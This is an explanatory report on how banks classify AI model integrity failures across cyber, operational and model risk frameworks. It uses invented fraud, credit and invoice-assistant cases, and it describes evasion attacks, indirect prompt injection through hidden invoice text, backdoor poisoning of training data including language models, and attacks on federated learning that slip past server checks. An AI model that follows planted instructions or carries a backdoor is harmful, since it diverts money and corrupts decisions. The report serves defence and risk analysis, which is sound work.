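# Classifying AI model integrity failures in cyber and operational risk frameworks

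## What a model integrity failure is and which frameworks must record it

A model integrity failure occurs when someone manipulates a model's inputs, instructions, training data or files, so that the model gives wrong outputs while the systems around it run normally. For example, a bank may let through a payment it should have stopped, or grant a loan it should have refused, with nothing unusual in its technical logs. Many kinds of organisation depend on models, but most of the material on classification comes from banking because banks work under the most detailed rules for recording what went wrong and what it cost.

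### Models, training and use

A model, in the broad sense, is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output. Bank regulators use the word more narrowly. The US Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates from data. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

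A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. Developers start with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed in past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that customers did or did not repay, and a training program adjusts the parameters a little at a time to bring the model's answers closer to those outcomes. When the answers are good enough, the developers save the parameters to a file. The software then applies the saved parameters to new inputs, and the file normally stays the same until someone trains the model again.

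Anyone recording a failure needs to distinguish tampering with training data from tampering with an input during use. The first changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model file contains the change, while the second corrupts only that input's output and does not change the file.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive systems from generative ones. A predictive model returns a score or a label, such as the likelihood that a card payment is fraudulent. A language model, the generative kind that matters most here, returns text. It also receives everything as text, so the user's instructions and the documents it works on reach it through the same channel. Developers can connect a language model to tools, programs that search a mailbox, look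 up an account or draft a payment. The software around the model runs a tool whenever the model's output contains a request for it, so a wrong output can become a wrong action.

### Three invented cases

Three invented cases make the classification problem concrete. None of them happened, and the figures are fictional too.

In the fraud case, a bank's predictive model scores every card payment, and the bank blocks those that score above a threshold. Criminals work out which payments score low, then take €600,000 in ten weeks through 4,000 payments, averaging €150, designed to stay under the threshold. Security researchers call this evasion, which means altering an input so that a predictive model misclassifies it.

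In the credit case, a supplier sells the bank a model for deciding loan applications. Someone has poisoned the training data by adding or altering examples so that the model approves applications naming one employer. The bank makes 120 loans of €12,000 each, €1.44 million in total, and loses €1.2 million of it before anyone discovers the manipulation after 14 months. This is a silent compromise, a lasting change to the model that ordinary performance checks do not reveal.

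In the assistant case, a language-model assistant reads invoices and drafts payments for staff to approve. One invoice contains hidden text, which the model follows as an instruction. The assistant drafts a payment of €85,000 to the wrong account, and an employee approves it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a document that the model reads.

### What "integrity" means

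Security specialists commonly distinguish three properties of information to protect, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes confidentiality as keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that authorised people can reach and use the information when they need it. A stolen customer list is a loss of confidentiality, a falsified ledger is a loss of integrity, and an offline payment system is a loss of availability.

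Definitions of integrity usually concern changes to data. NIST's online glossary lists about two dozen definitions from the institute's publications, and nearly all concern unauthorised alteration or destruction of data. By that test, it is hard to find an integrity breach in the fraud case. The payment records accurately show what the criminals paid, the model file is identical to the one the bank approved, and the scoring software ran without a fault, but the scores were wrong. The assistant case looks similar, because the archived invoice is unchanged and nobody altered the model.

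In the credit case, someone did tamper with data, but before the bank had a model. The bank's copy of the model file therefore matches the supplier's original, and comparing the two shows only that nobody altered the model after delivery.

People who study attacks on models use "integrity" in another sense. Vassilev, in slides on the NIST work, defines integrity violations as attacks that "cause incorrect model output", and lists them alongside availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. All three cases meet this definition of an integrity violation. This sense has some precedent outside AI. Two NIST glossary entries, written for navigation and satellite services, treat integrity as a measure of how far users can trust that the information they receive is correct. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether the fraud case is a loss of integrity, and each could cite an official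 definition.

### Cyber risk, operational risk and model risk

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. Its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023) defines cyber risk as the probability of cyber incidents combined with their impact. A cyber incident is an observable event that harms the cyber security of an information system or the information in it, "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". Opinion was divided on that last clause during the 2023 revision, but the Board kept it because most financial authorities already used the term that broadly. The lexicon reserves "cyber attack" for malicious attempts.

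A manipulated model can therefore count as a cyber incident whether or not anyone acted maliciously, provided that cyber security suffered. The Board defines cyber security in terms of the CIA triad. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", and a false fraud score is inaccurate. The Board adds that other properties "can also be involved", including reliability, meaning consistent intended behaviour and results, which a manipulated model lacks. A security team thus has good grounds to record all three cases, though a team that uses the narrower NIST definitions could reasonably leave out the fraud case.

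Operational risk is much broader. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, defines it in *Definitions and application* (2023) as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. It covers fraud by outsiders, staff mistakes and server failures, and on almost any reading it also covers the invented cases.

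The US and EU definitions of model risk differ on whether a loss must come from an error. US regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may come from decisions based on their output. This definition does not require an error, and the regulators note that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if people misuse it. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation for banks defines model risk in terms of losses from decisions "principally based on the output of internal models", where the losses arise from errors in the design, development, parameter estimation, implementation, use or monitoring of those models.

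The word "errors" is hard to apply when an outsider has fooled the model on purpose. The EU definition mentions manipulation, but only of "the modelling parameters", and only as an example of using a model for something it was not built to do. That seems to describe a bank's own staff adjusting settings more than criminals shaping card payments. A bank could still bring the fraud case under the definition, since the list of errors includes late or ineffective monitoring and ten weeks is a long time to miss 4,000 bad payments. In the other two cases, it is unclear whether a supplier's credit model counts as an "internal" model, and whether the €85,000 payment was principally based on the assistant's output, since an employee approved it.

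The US guidance does not cover the assistant case, because the regulators considered generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) too new and fast-changing to include. They left banks to decide on suitable controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the guidance to national banks, says that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of these systems. The model in the fraud case falls within the guidance because it is a conventional statistical model.

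These risks overlap. The EU's legal definition of operational risk includes model risk and information and communication technology (ICT) risk, and the Financial Stability Board treats cyber risk as part of operational risk. A single loss can fall under operational, cyber and model risk at once, as the fraud case plausibly does.

### What a risk taxonomy is for

A risk taxonomy is an agreed list of categories, with definitions, for labelling risks and losses. Without one, a bank's card division might file an event under "fraud" while its lending division files a similar event under "IT", and the bank could not count the two together. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) calls on banks to keep a common taxonomy for this reason. The committee warns that inconsistent terms make a bank more likely to leave a risk uncategorised or with nobody responsible for it.

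Taxonomy designers usually want categories to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning that every event belongs in exactly one category, so that each loss is counted once. If the bank recorded the €600,000 loss from the fraud case as both fraud and a model failure, its total would show €1.2 million. If the loss fit neither category, the total would omit it.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's detailed banking rules, built its list of loss categories on this principle. Its *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) sets out seven event types, divided into 26 narrower categories, with no residual "other" category. A category records only one aspect of an event that may have several, so the EBA also provides attributes, or flags. A bank can attach any number of these to a loss to mark features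 such as model risk or a cyber-attack. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 28 May 2026, establishes an operational risk taxonomy following the EBA's drafts.

Many firms also keep separate lists for the causes of an event, the event itself and its impacts. ORX, an association through which financial firms share data on operational losses, calls this the "bow tie", in which several causes lead to one event and the event has several impacts. ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) draws on material from 50 financial firms. Most sorted causes under people, process, systems and external factors, and only a small share limited impacts to financial ones.

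In the assistant case, the external cause is the person who hid text in the invoice. A systems cause is a language model that treats text in a document as an instruction. There may also be a process cause, if the approval step did not compare the account number with the supplier's details on file. The event is a payment to the wrong account. The impact is a loss of €85,000 and possibly a dispute with the real supplier, who has not been paid.

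Separating causes from events matters because the same event can have different causes. A prompt injection can send a payment to the wrong account, and so can a clerk who mistypes the account number. Both belong in a count of misdirected payments, but only the first belongs in a count of prompt injections. If the list of events included "AI attack", which is a cause, the bank would have to choose between that category and "fraud" for a loss that is both.

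The EBA considered adding a list of causes but decided against it because it thought event types, categories and flags already let banks and supervisors identify the main ones. That seems optimistic for manipulated models, since a fraud loss with a model risk flag could mean either that criminals deceived a good model or that the model was poor from the start.

### One event, several records

Several sets of rules can apply to the same event, and they differ in how binding they are. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, EU banks above a certain size must keep a data set of their operational losses covering ten years. The EBA gives the threshold as €750 million on the business indicator, which measures a bank's volume of business, and supervisors can exempt some banks below €1 billion. For the annual loss figure, the EBA cites minimum amounts of €20,000 and €100,000, which come from different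 articles. The assistant case meets only the lower minimum. The fraud case meets both only if the bank treats the 4,000 payments, of around €150 each, as one event.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to record every ICT-related incident and report the major ones to their supervisor. By contrast, US model risk guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators describe an inventory of models as common industry practice.

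Inside the bank, the label that an event receives usually determines who deals with it. The credit case can carry at least four:

| Label | What supports it | Team that would usually take it |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Someone tampered with training data | Information security |
| Fraud loss | Someone planted a rule that releases the bank's money | Fraud prevention |
| Model error | The model approved loans that it should have refused | Model risk management |
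| Supplier failure | The fault arrived inside a product that the bank bought | Supplier management |

All four labels are correct, but each leads to a different record. The security team would date the event from the tampering, the fraud team from the first loan, and the supplier managers from the delivery of the model. The recorded amounts can also differ, because the bank paid out €1.44 million and lost €1.2 million. Each team also has some reason to think the event belongs to another team. The security team finds no intrusion into the bank's own systems, and the model team finds that the model passed its checks. For the first 14 months, the bank sees only borrowers who have stopped paying and books the losses as bad loans, so the question of which team should record the event doesn't come up.

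## Identifying what was manipulated: inputs, instructions, training data or model files

An organization can't decide which team should record an event until it knows whether the attacker changed an input, an instruction in text that the model reads, the training data or the model file. What the attacker changed also determines how many of the model's outputs are suspect. If criminals manipulated the details of one payment, only that payment's score is suspect, but if someone altered the training data, so is every decision the model has made since it went into use.

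Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers on generative systems by their access. An attacker may be able to send inputs to the model, edit documents it will read, add or alter training examples, or change its parameters. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on financial AI and divides them into 17 kinds across training, use and day-to-day operation. It treats finance separately because a model's output there often triggers an automatic action, such as blocking a payment, and the results of that action can return as training data. A small manipulation can then keep causing harm after the attacker has stopped.

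### Inputs: evasion

Write x for a payment's features (amount, time, merchant and so on), f(x) for the score that the fraud model gives it and t for the threshold at which the bank blocks it. The payment that the criminal would like to make scores too high, so f(x) ≥ t. The criminal therefore looks for the smallest change, δ, that gets it through:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) < t and x + δ ∈ P

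Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and P is the set of payments that someone could actually make. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a €400 payment at three in the morning scores 0.86. Cutting the amount to €150 lowers the score to 0.82, and moving the payment to midday brings it to 0.77, so the bank lets it through.

In research on images, a small change is one that a person wouldn't notice. A card criminal cares more about how much extra work the change requires. In the fraud case, taking €600,000 would need 1,500 payments of €400, but it needs 4,000 payments of €150. The criminal makes the extra payments to stay under the threshold, and would have to make even more if the bank lowered it.

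An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which features to change and in which direction. Most criminals don't have the parameters and must learn by trial and error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, and some work even if the attacker sees only the final decision, not a score. The attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and use that attack against the real model, because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. But each attempt against a card fraud model is a payment, which costs money and leaves a record.

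#### Why financial data restricts the attacker

Attackers have less freedom to alter a payment record than an image, in which they can change any pixel slightly. The record is a row in a table, and attackers can't control most of its columns. Zeng and colleagues list transaction amounts, merchant codes and timestamps as features that attackers adjust. A criminal can't change the age of the cardholder's account, and can change the cardholder's average spending over the past month only by making more payments. Some columns, such as merchant codes, hold categories and can't be changed by a small amount. Others depend on each other. For example, a total has to equal the sum of its parts, and company accounts have to balance.

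Methods developed for images ignore these restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies in network security, a field with similar constraints, which found that such methods produce inputs that could not exist. The formal statement therefore needs the set P, because an experiment that leaves it out may report a weakness that no criminal could use. P also helps the person recording an event. If the suspicious payments are unusual only in features that the payer controls, evasion is a plausible explanation, but an odd value in a column that the bank calculates itself suggests another cause.

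Evasion in practice is often crude. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors said that one man got fake driving licences past the system by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. An investigator shouldn't rule out evasion just because the attackers seem to lack technical skill.

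#### An experiment on credit models

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tests whether evasion works better when markets are under strain. Baviskar used loans made in 2014 and 2015 through the US platform Lending Club, and split them using the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, into 166,027 loans from calm periods (VIX below 15) and 100,976 from stressed periods (above 20). He trained a separate model built from decision trees for each group and tested it on 2,000 loans from that group. The attack changed each loan's features in ten steps, by no more than 0.1 per feature, in whichever direction hurt the prediction most.

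The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Both models scored 1.0000 before the attack. Afterwards the calm model scored 0.9554 and the stress model 0.9123, so the stress model's score fell 1.97 times as much.

Baviskar also reports the missed-risk rate, the share of loans that went bad without the model flagging them. The headline claim is that stress makes the attack nearly three times as harmful on this measure. That figure comes from one threshold out of three:

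| Threshold (percentile of predicted risk) | Missed-risk rate, calm | Missed-risk rate, stress | Increase under stress divided by increase in calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.9% to 2.3% (up 1.4 points) | 1.6% to 5.8% (up 4.1 points) | 2.93 |
| 90th | 2.9% to 7.2% (up 4.3 points) | 5.5% to 9.6% (up 4.1 points) | 0.95 |
| 95th | 4.3% to 8.6% (up 4.3 points) | 7.4% to 12.1% (up 4.7 points) | 1.09 |

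(The increases are those that Baviskar reports, so one of them differs slightly from the difference between the rounded rates.)

At the 90th percentile, the attack does slightly less damage under stress than in calm periods, and at the 95th it does slightly more. These numbers make it hard to accept Baviskar's claim that the pattern persists across thresholds. The estimated loss per loan doesn't support the claim either, since it rose by $334 in calm periods and by $320 under stress.

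A threshold at the 90th percentile flags the riskiest 10% of loans. Since 17.4% of the calm test loans went bad, such a rule must miss at least two in five of them, yet the reported miss rate before the attack is 2.9%, so the thresholds can't be as described. A score of 1.0000 is also implausible for predicting whether people repay loans, and usually means that the inputs include something recorded after the outcome. Baviskar attributes it to the "high separability" of the features. Each period also has its own model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of market strain from a difference between the two models.

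Baviskar, an independent researcher, acknowledges not having tested attacks limited to the features that a borrower could change. The experiment does show that small changes across all features can badly disrupt a tree-based credit model, with accuracy falling from above 99% to about 60% in both periods. Bad loans made up less than a fifth of each test set, so most of the new errors must have been good borrowers marked as risky, and a fraudster would not bother to cause such errors. A bank should be wary of using the threefold figure to argue that the fraud case would have cost more in a recession.

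The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples with the correct labels to the training data. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many other proposed defences have later been defeated. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group of researchers who got round 13 published defences by designing a separate attack for each.

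### Instructions: prompt injection

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. In a properly written payment program, for example, nothing typed into the supplier name field can change what the program does next.

A language model has no such field. The software around it combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the contents of the invoice into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, the software adds that token to the end, and the process repeats. Every token already in the sequence can affect the calculation, including those from the invoice.

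Developers try to create a boundary by putting markers around each part of the text and training the model to give the system prompt priority over documents. This makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in an invoice. However, the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, with no complete list of the wordings for which it fails.

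Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values to the database separately. Language models in ordinary use have no equivalent safeguard, because they read a document and respond to it in the same operation. For example, an assistant can extract the amount due from an invoice only if the invoice's text can influence its output.

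In a direct injection, the person using the model types the instruction. The injection in the assistant case was indirect, so the attacker only had to send an invoice and needed neither an account at the bank nor any use of the assistant. The bank's software extracted the invoice's text, including an instruction hidden from human readers, and placed it in the model's input sequence. The model followed the instruction and produced a request for the payment tool containing the attacker's account number. The tool, working as designed, then drafted the payment.

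Attackers can hide the text in several ways. Vassilev and colleagues mention instructions in parts of a page that don't display, encoded instructions that the model can decode, and short instructions that send the model to another page for the rest. Zeng and colleagues add zero-width characters, which the model receives but a screen doesn't show. A printout of the invoice may therefore look harmless, so the bank needs to keep the text the model received as well as the document the employee saw.

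Indirect injection can do more than misdirect payments. Researchers have used it to make systems summarise sources incorrectly, hide particular sources, and send a user's uploaded files to an outside address. The last example mainly harms confidentiality, although the attacker caused it by corrupting the model's output, so an event can belong under more than one heading.

#### How long an injection lasts

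An instruction in one invoice normally affects only the task in which the model reads that invoice. Its effect can last much longer if the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a store of documents for material relevant to each question. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single crafted document in such a store was enough to steer the system's output. They also describe injections that spread, where a malicious email contains instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

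For the purposes of a record, planting documents in a store is persistent input manipulation, though researchers call it "knowledge base poisoning". It leaves the training data and the model's parameters unchanged, and deleting the documents stops them from affecting later answers. An analyst who files it as data poisoning because of its name would send investigators to the model's developer to look for a nonexistent fault.

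#### What defences achieve

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, mark untrusted text so that the model is more likely to treat it as data, remove anything that looks like an instruction, or use a second model to screen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that no available measure protects fully against every technique. A screening model can also be attacked, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

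Test results deserve some caution. A filter that stops 95% of the attacks in a test has been tried only against those attacks, and an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that evaluations of direct attacks may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

They advise designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the consequences. A bank could split the work between models with different permissions, so that the one reading invoices can't request a payment. In the assistant case, a simpler change would have been enough. If the software had taken the account number from the bank's own supplier records and ignored any number in the model's output, the hidden text could have manipulated the model without moving the money. The employee's approval was a weaker control because the draft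 on the screen came from the manipulated model.

### Training data: poisoning and backdoors

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its total error on the examples. If an attacker has added examples, that total has two parts:

total error = error on clean examples + error on poisoned examples

When clean and poisoned training examples conflict, the model ends up with a compromise between them and becomes less accurate. A backdoor avoids this conflict by using a trigger that clean examples almost never contain. The attacker adds the trigger to training examples that have the attacker's desired answer. The model can then learn to give that answer when the trigger is present, while its other answers stay nearly the same. Error falls on both the clean and the poisoned examples, so nothing looks wrong during training.

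Vassilev and colleagues describe the first demonstration of a backdoor attack, in 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained model assigned any image with the patch to that class and classified other images normally.

Ordinary checks miss a backdoor because their test data rarely contains its trigger. Suppose the supplier in the credit case tests its model on 10,000 past applications, of which five name the favoured employer. If the model gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. The bank's own test would give a similar result.

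#### Three kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment on insurance claims in which researchers flipped 5% of the training labels at random, marking some fraudulent claims as honest and vice versa. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. A fall that large would show up in routine monitoring, so this sort of attack is unlikely to stay hidden for long. In another example, on market price prediction, researchers chose which labels to flip based on past profits. Flipping 10% increased trading losses by more than 130%.

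Subpopulation poisoning affects only one group of cases. The attacker selects people who share certain features and adds mislabelled examples of them to the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this takes little knowledge of the model, and the number of examples needed is proportional to the size of the group. Targeting a small employer would therefore take only a few. They also cite a proof that there is a limit to how well any defence against such attacks can work.

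With a backdoor, the attacker can attach the trigger to any input they choose. The credit case could be subpopulation poisoning or a backdoor, depending on whether the 120 borrowers actually worked for the employer. If they all did, the attacker has favoured a real group. If they only wrote its name on the form, the name works as a trigger, and anyone who knows it can use it. The employer's payroll therefore limits the number of possible bad loans only if the bank checks where applicants work.

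An experiment on Lending Club data is closer to the credit case than the insurance experiment is. Two firms with different information about the same customers trained a model together, and the attacking firm couldn't see which customers had defaulted. Zeng and colleagues report that the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time while the model's AUROC on its normal task held up. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in a credit model without controlling the labels, so checking that every training label is correct doesn't rule out poisoning.

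#### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Large language models train on text from across the public web, which raises the question of whether a few poisoned documents can affect a model. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1%, which would be an enormous quantity of text for the largest models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained some models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing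 power, so the largest of these models saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. They repeated every combination three times.

The researchers wanted the model to write nonsense after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the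 smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The result also held for fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as a clean version. Similar-looking phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so someone testing for one could come close to the trigger and still see nothing.

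This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't protect a language model, but it has limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Producing nonsense is also a simple behaviour, and the researchers don't know whether a more complex one, such as altering an account number in particular circumstances, would take more documents. The figure of 250 also doesn't apply to the model in the credit case, which is a different kind of model trained on tables, so a bank has no reliable figure for how many false records it would take to corrupt its supplier's model.

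#### How the data gets in, and how long it stays

To poison a model's training data, an attacker has to get the poisoned data into the training set. Publishers distribute some language model datasets as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how feasible this is.

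Models that keep learning in use are more exposed because their inputs become training data. All the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve such models. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its 2016 release on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to weaken Gmail's spam filter. Other attackers submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious files, until the service misclassified the family.

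Poisoning can also build up slowly. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulation in which an attacker added a few bad examples each time the model was retrained. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial and very simple, so the numbers are weak evidence about a real credit model, but a bank that sets its alarm by the change since the last retraining could miss a similar build-up. It would also look a lot like drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that happens when customers or markets change.

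Deleting the poisoned examples after training doesn't fix the model, because they have already affected its parameters. Someone has to retrain the model on clean data, repair it or withdraw it. In the credit case, the bank can withdraw the model by itself, but it can't retrain or repair it alone.

### Model files: tampering in the supply chain

Few banks build a model from scratch. One company trains a general model, another adapts it to a task, a vendor packages it, and the bank installs the result. At each stage someone could alter the model file or swap it for another.

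The most direct method is to change the model's parameters. This can create the same backdoor as poisoned data, but the training data is clean, so searching it won't reveal the attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe other methods for an attacker with access to the developer's training system. One is to make malicious changes to the model's structure, which matter most when a firm pays a cloud service to do its training. Another is to interfere with the random choices that training programs make, which can lower the model's accuracy on selected classes without any change to the data.

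A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code, which runs on the bank's computers when someone loads the file. Security software has a fair chance of detecting this code, as it would in any other program. If the code steals passwords but doesn't change the model's outputs, the event is a conventional intrusion rather than a model integrity failure.

#### What a check of the file can establish

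The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so a buyer can recalculate it and compare it with the one the publisher posted. A match rules out tampering only between publication and delivery, so this check can't detect the earlier manipulation in the credit case.

Reading the model file is not much use either, because its parameters are numbers with no individual meaning, unlike source code, which a programmer can check line by line. Vassilev and colleagues mention theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, although it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice. They also cite experiments in which a backdoor survived when later users fine-tuned the model or gave it extra safety training. A bank that adapts a bought model to its own customers therefore can't assume that this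 has removed any backdoor.

In the credit case, the bank's losses are the same whether the training data was poisoned or the model file was altered, but the distinction matters because it determines the remedy. If someone changed the parameters after training, the supplier can retrain on the data it already has and get a clean model. If the data was poisoned, retraining on it reproduces the fault, and every other model the supplier has built from that data is suspect too.

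#### Shared training

Banks that want to detect money laundering together but can't share customer records sometimes use federated learning. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. The server has no access to the data behind the changes, so a dishonest participant, or an intruder in one bank's systems, can send changes designed to corrupt the joint model. Zeng and colleagues describe the possible result as a "safe passage", a type of transaction that the joint model stops flagging.

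The server can discard contributions that look unusual, but researchers have found ways to evade this check. An attacker can send small changes that push in the same direction and add up over many rounds, or imitate the statistics of honest contributions. Zeng and colleagues report that an attack of the second type succeeded 98% of the time against a defence built to catch imbalances. Like many of the shared-training experiments in their survey, that test used a standard collection of small images, so it is stronger evidence about the defence than about banks.

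Shared training also makes it harder to tell whether the training data or the model file was manipulated. A participant that poisons its own training data and then trains on it normally has caused data poisoning, while one that edits the parameter changes before sending them has tampered with the model. The server receives the same kind of message in both cases, so an investigator would be able to tell which occurred only from the participant's own records.

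The table sets out the four routes. None of the three invented cases involves tampering with a model file.

| Route | What the attacker changed | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The features of an input | Ability to submit inputs, such as card payments | That input only, but the attacker can repeat it until the bank changes the model or threshold | Fraud case |
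| Indirect prompt injection | Text in a document or web page | Ability to place text where the model will read it | As long as the model can still read the text | Assistant case |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Examples in the training data | Ability to add or alter training examples | Until someone retrains the model on clean data, repairs it or withdraws it | Credit case |
| File tampering | Parameters, structure or code | Access to the file, the training system or a supplier | Until someone replaces the file with a clean one | None |

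## Separating the failure from an ordinary breach and an ordinary error

A security team investigating the fraud case will look for an intruder, and a model team will look for a mistake in the model, but both are likely to find nothing. The case resembles a breach because someone acted against the bank, and it resembles an error because every system worked but the answers were wrong. The bank has to know how the case differs from each, because the usual response to either would not fix the problem.

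### How it differs from a breach

For comparison, take a thief who steals an employee's password, logs in to the payments database and changes some account numbers.

In an ordinary breach, a thief enters a database without permission, whereas people who attack models often use only the access they are allowed. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 deliberate attacks and marks whether each breaks the usual rules on access. Seven don't, including evasion and data poisoning. The other four are tampering with a model as someone downloads it, exploiting an ordinary software bug, and two kinds of abuse by a dishonest supplier.

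Any cardholder may make payments and any supplier may send an invoice, so the fraud and assistant cases fit this pattern. The credit case also fits if the attacker submitted false applications that later became training examples, because that involved no unauthorised access. If the attacker instead broke into the supplier's database to plant them, the supplier also had a conventional breach. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes conventional weaknesses as possible entry points for attacks on models, so one event can be both a conventional breach and a model integrity failure.

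#### The flaw and the patch

Investigators of a conventional breach can usually point to the flaw, such as a weak password or a faulty line of code. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) contrasts this with AI agents, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters with no chain of cause and effect that anyone can inspect. Many fraud models are easier to inspect. If the model consists of decision trees, an analyst can follow a payment through them and see that the amount and the hour lowered its score. But the analyst won't have found a defect, because the model correctly learned that small midday payments are usually honest.

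*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) calls this kind of weakness a behavioural susceptibility, a condition under which an attacker can steer the system away from its purpose. The weakness may lie partly outside the model, as with the payment tool in the assistant case.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many experienced security staff expect prompt injection to have the same fix as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

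He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", an old security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Like Vassilev and colleagues, he therefore recommends limiting what the system can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that, while processing someone's text, a model should have only that person's privileges. Under that rule, the assistant could not have drafted the €85,000 payment.

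The fraud model has no complete fix, for a different reason. The bank can lower the threshold, but any threshold that lets honest customers shop also lets through some payments that criminals can imitate. Retraining may help, though Hayum and colleagues point out that with AI agents it is hard to confirm afterwards that a weakness has gone. A bank that closes such an event as "patched" is probably overstating what it did.

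#### Traces and recovery

The password thief leaves a login record and altered account numbers, while the fraud case leaves 4,000 valid payment records in which only the pattern of amounts and times looks odd. For language models, David C suggests logging inputs, outputs and tool use, including failed tool requests, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

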